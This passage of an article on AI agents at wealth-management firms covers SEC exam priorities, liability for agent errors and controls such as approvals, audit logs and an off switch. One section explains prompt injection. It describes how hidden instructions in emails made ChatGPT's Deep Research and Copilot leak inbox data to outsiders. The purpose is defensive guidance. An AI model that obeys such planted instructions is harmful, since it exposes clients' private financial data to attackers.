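The SEC (2026) published its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year on 23 October. The emerging technologies they cover include "super intelligence" (SI). Hunter explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use this term for artificial intelligence. To the examiners, an RIA with an ordinary AI notetaker therefore uses SI.

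Most of the SEC's 2027 exam priorities are familiar. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that fiduciary duty, conflicts and compliance programmes are again at the top. Examiners will also look at firms that have grown through mergers or have scattered branch offices. That describes Focus Financial Partners and some of the other large firms Nevis wants to sell to.

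According to the law firm MoFo, which Hunter cites, examiners' priorities the previous year concentrated on what firms claimed about their AI, while the new ones give more weight to defending against other people's use of AI, such as a faked voicemail from the boss asking for an urgent wire. Examiners still cover firms' own use of AI, and Almazora's report on the Nevis funding mentions policies on back-office work and fraud detection as part of their focus.

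The SEC's 2026 examination priorities were closer to Nevis's business in some ways. Mondaq's *2026 SEC Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers* describes checks on whether firms supervise AI even in back-office functions, and Proskauer highlighted advisers that give third parties access to client accounts without adequate controls. Mayer Brown (2025) noted the focus on vendors under Regulation S-P. A firm would be unwise to dismiss these as last year's concerns, because the SEC says its priorities aren't exhaustive and the underlying rules still apply.

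SEC examiners plan to use AI themselves, which may help them find more problems. But their new handbook states that staff do "not consent" to AI notetakers in meetings, so a firm whose software records every call by default should turn it off before calls with SEC staff.

### A wrong beneficiary

Suppose the husband from the first section opens a retirement account with $400,000. In the meeting he says that his daughter, who has a disability, should get 70% of it and his son 30%. The agent enters 50% for each. If nobody notices before he dies, the daughter will get $200,000 instead of $280,000.

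Several people have a chance to catch the mistake, and each has a reason to miss it.

| Who checks | What they see | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The software's fixed rules | Two shares that add up to 100% | The entry is valid |
| Operations associate | The form and the meeting summary | The summary may have left out the percentages |
| Adviser | The finished application | The meeting was three weeks ago |
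| The husband | The form he signs | It is one line among many pages |
| Custodian | A complete, signed form | It has no record of the conversation |

The adviser is best placed to catch the mistake, because no one else at the firm heard what the client said. The annual review is another chance to catch it, if someone reads the beneficiaries aloud.

The custodian will normally pay out according to the signed form, even if the husband's will divides the money differently. It followed its customer's instructions, so it is unlikely to owe the daughter anything.

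The advisory firm is the obvious party for a client to pursue over an agent's mistake. A claim would usually rest on state law, for negligence or for breach of contract or fiduciary duty, and many advisory contracts send disputes to arbitration. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the Advisers Act lets clients cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover their fees, but not sue for damages. The SEC can bring its own case against the firm even if nobody lost money.

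Wealth advisers are unlikely to escape liability by blaming an AI agent for a mistake. Air Canada tried a similar defence before a tribunal in British Columbia in 2024, after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the airline had to pay. The decision involved a few hundred dollars and doesn't bind American courts, but they would probably be no more lenient with a fiduciary.

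The firm would have better arguments than that. The husband signed the form, so the firm could say he accepted the split or was partly to blame. The daughter may not have been a client. And the husband's estate arguably lost nothing, since the account would never have passed through it. Courts in many states let intended heirs sue a lawyer who botches a will, but it's less settled whether they can sue a financial adviser. Her best evidence would be the transcript, if the firm kept it.

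She would have a harder time suing Nevis. Neither she nor her father had a contract with it, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages to strangers for negligence that caused only financial loss. So what Nevis pays depends mostly on its contract with the firm.

Nevis's contracts aren't public. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the customer's fees for the previous year, exclude indirect losses, and make the customer responsible for reviewing the output. If a firm pays $10,000 a year for each of three advisers, such a cap would be $30,000. On an $80,000 loss, the firm would still have to pay $50,000 plus its legal costs, even if Nevis accepted the blame. The firm's professional liability insurance might cover that, but some insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI, so the firm should check its policy before buying the software.

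A large customer can negotiate for a higher cap, especially for data breaches, and for a right to the full activity log when something goes wrong. It should also ask for notice before Nevis changes the underlying language model, because a new model may fail on different cases from the ones the firm tested. A small RIA will probably get the standard terms.

### A wrong transfer

Mistakes with transfers come to light sooner and can be harder to reverse. Say the couple want to send a $50,000 deposit on a house, and the agent gets one digit of the account number wrong. Under US wire transfer law, the receiving bank may generally rely on the number even if the name doesn't match. The money could go to a stranger's account, and getting it back might depend on how quickly someone reports the error and whether the stranger has spent it.

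A worse case is one in which the email with the account number came from a thief who had broken into the couple's mailbox. The agent might copy every digit correctly, and the money would still go to the thief. Firms usually guard against this by having an employee call the client on a number already on file, and that call is worth keeping however good the software gets.

Custodians offer some protection. Schwab guarantees to cover clients' losses from unauthorised activity. But InvestmentNews reported that in November 2025, when Schwab made some clients reset their passwords, it warned that giving a login to an outside vendor "may void" that protection. An adviser's software doesn't need the client's password. Still, a transfer that an authorised firm sends by mistake might not count as unauthorised, and the client would then have to seek compensation from the RIA. This seems a good reason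 for Schwab to open money movement last, and for firms not to rush it.

### Hidden instructions and leaked data

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so if a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The sentence can be where a person wouldn't look, or in a form a person can't see. Model developers haven't found a way to prevent prompt injection entirely.

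The programmer Simon Willison has described an AI agent as dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send information out. An adviser's agent tends to meet all three conditions, since it can see balances and tax returns, reads emails from clients and strangers, and drafts or sends replies.

In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which users could connect to their email. A single message with hidden instructions could make the agent send personal information from the inbox to an outsider, without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before the disclosure. Three months earlier Aim Security had disclosed a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, which Microsoft also fixed. OpenAI and Microsoft have far bigger security teams than Nevis, a start-up with 70 staff. There is no public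 report of such an attack on Nevis or its direct rivals, though few outsiders have probably looked.

Clients' data can also leak without an attacker. If a firm has two clients called Robert Smith, an agent that confuses their records might email one man's balance to the other. An agent could make this mistake a hundred times in an afternoon, far more often than an employee could.

With the shared store, a thief may need only one login to reach copies of much of a client's information. Previously, getting all of it meant breaking into the CRM, the planning software, the email and the custodian's website. A firm can reduce this risk by connecting only the systems a task needs and deleting old transcripts, but each step makes the product slightly less useful, because the firm is paying partly for the ability to search everything at once.

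### Approval points, logs and an off switch

Many firms started using AI before they had rules for it. In Schwab's 2025 study of independent advisers, which Cohen cites, 57% of RIAs let employees explore AI but only 35% had formal AI policies, so at least 22% allowed it without one. The gap may have narrowed. *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, July 2026) reports a survey in which 85% of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 points in a year.

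The most useful control is to give an agent only the permissions it needs. An agent without permission to change a bank account can't change one, even if it reads a hidden instruction to do so, whereas a written instruction to the model not to change one can fail. The next most useful control is an approval step, and Salvi wants a human in the loop for every use. That seems right for anything that leaves the firm, but for internal notes it may take more time than it is worth.

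Approval catches mistakes only if staff check what they approve. An employee who approves 40 items a day, of which one in fifty is wrong, will see about four mistakes in five working days and will soon be tempted to approve the rest without checking. A firm can test whether staff are checking by planting errors. If it plants 20 and staff catch 16, the catch rate is 80%, though with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

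Emails are a particular problem because agents can write so many. Firms traditionally check a sample of the messages their advisers send. InvestmentNews' August column on the compliance start-ups Hadrius and Greenboard explains that language models can now read nearly all of those messages in context. Advisers have been slow to buy such tools, partly because a full search might turn up problems the firm would then have to deal with, which is understandable but would not persuade an examiner.

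Steinberg told Cohen that every tool that touches client data needs an audit log and a named owner. For the husband's account, a good log would show which meeting the agent read, which model it used, the percentages it proposed, who approved them and what the custodian received. Without the entries between the meeting and the custodian, the firm would know that the form was wrong but not whether the agent got the percentages wrong or an employee mistyped them. Tandems advertises a full log of every AI-assisted client interaction, and each Zeplyn workflow has a recorded owner.

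Tandems also lets a firm shut off a single skill, a single model or all AI activity. Nevis may well have a similar control, but it doesn't appear to have described one publicly. Shutting off the agents can leave work half done, with an application submitted but the CRM not updated, so staff also need a list of what the agents were doing when they stopped. The firm should also know how to revoke the software's access directly at the custodian, because the vendor's switch may not work if the vendor itself has a problem.
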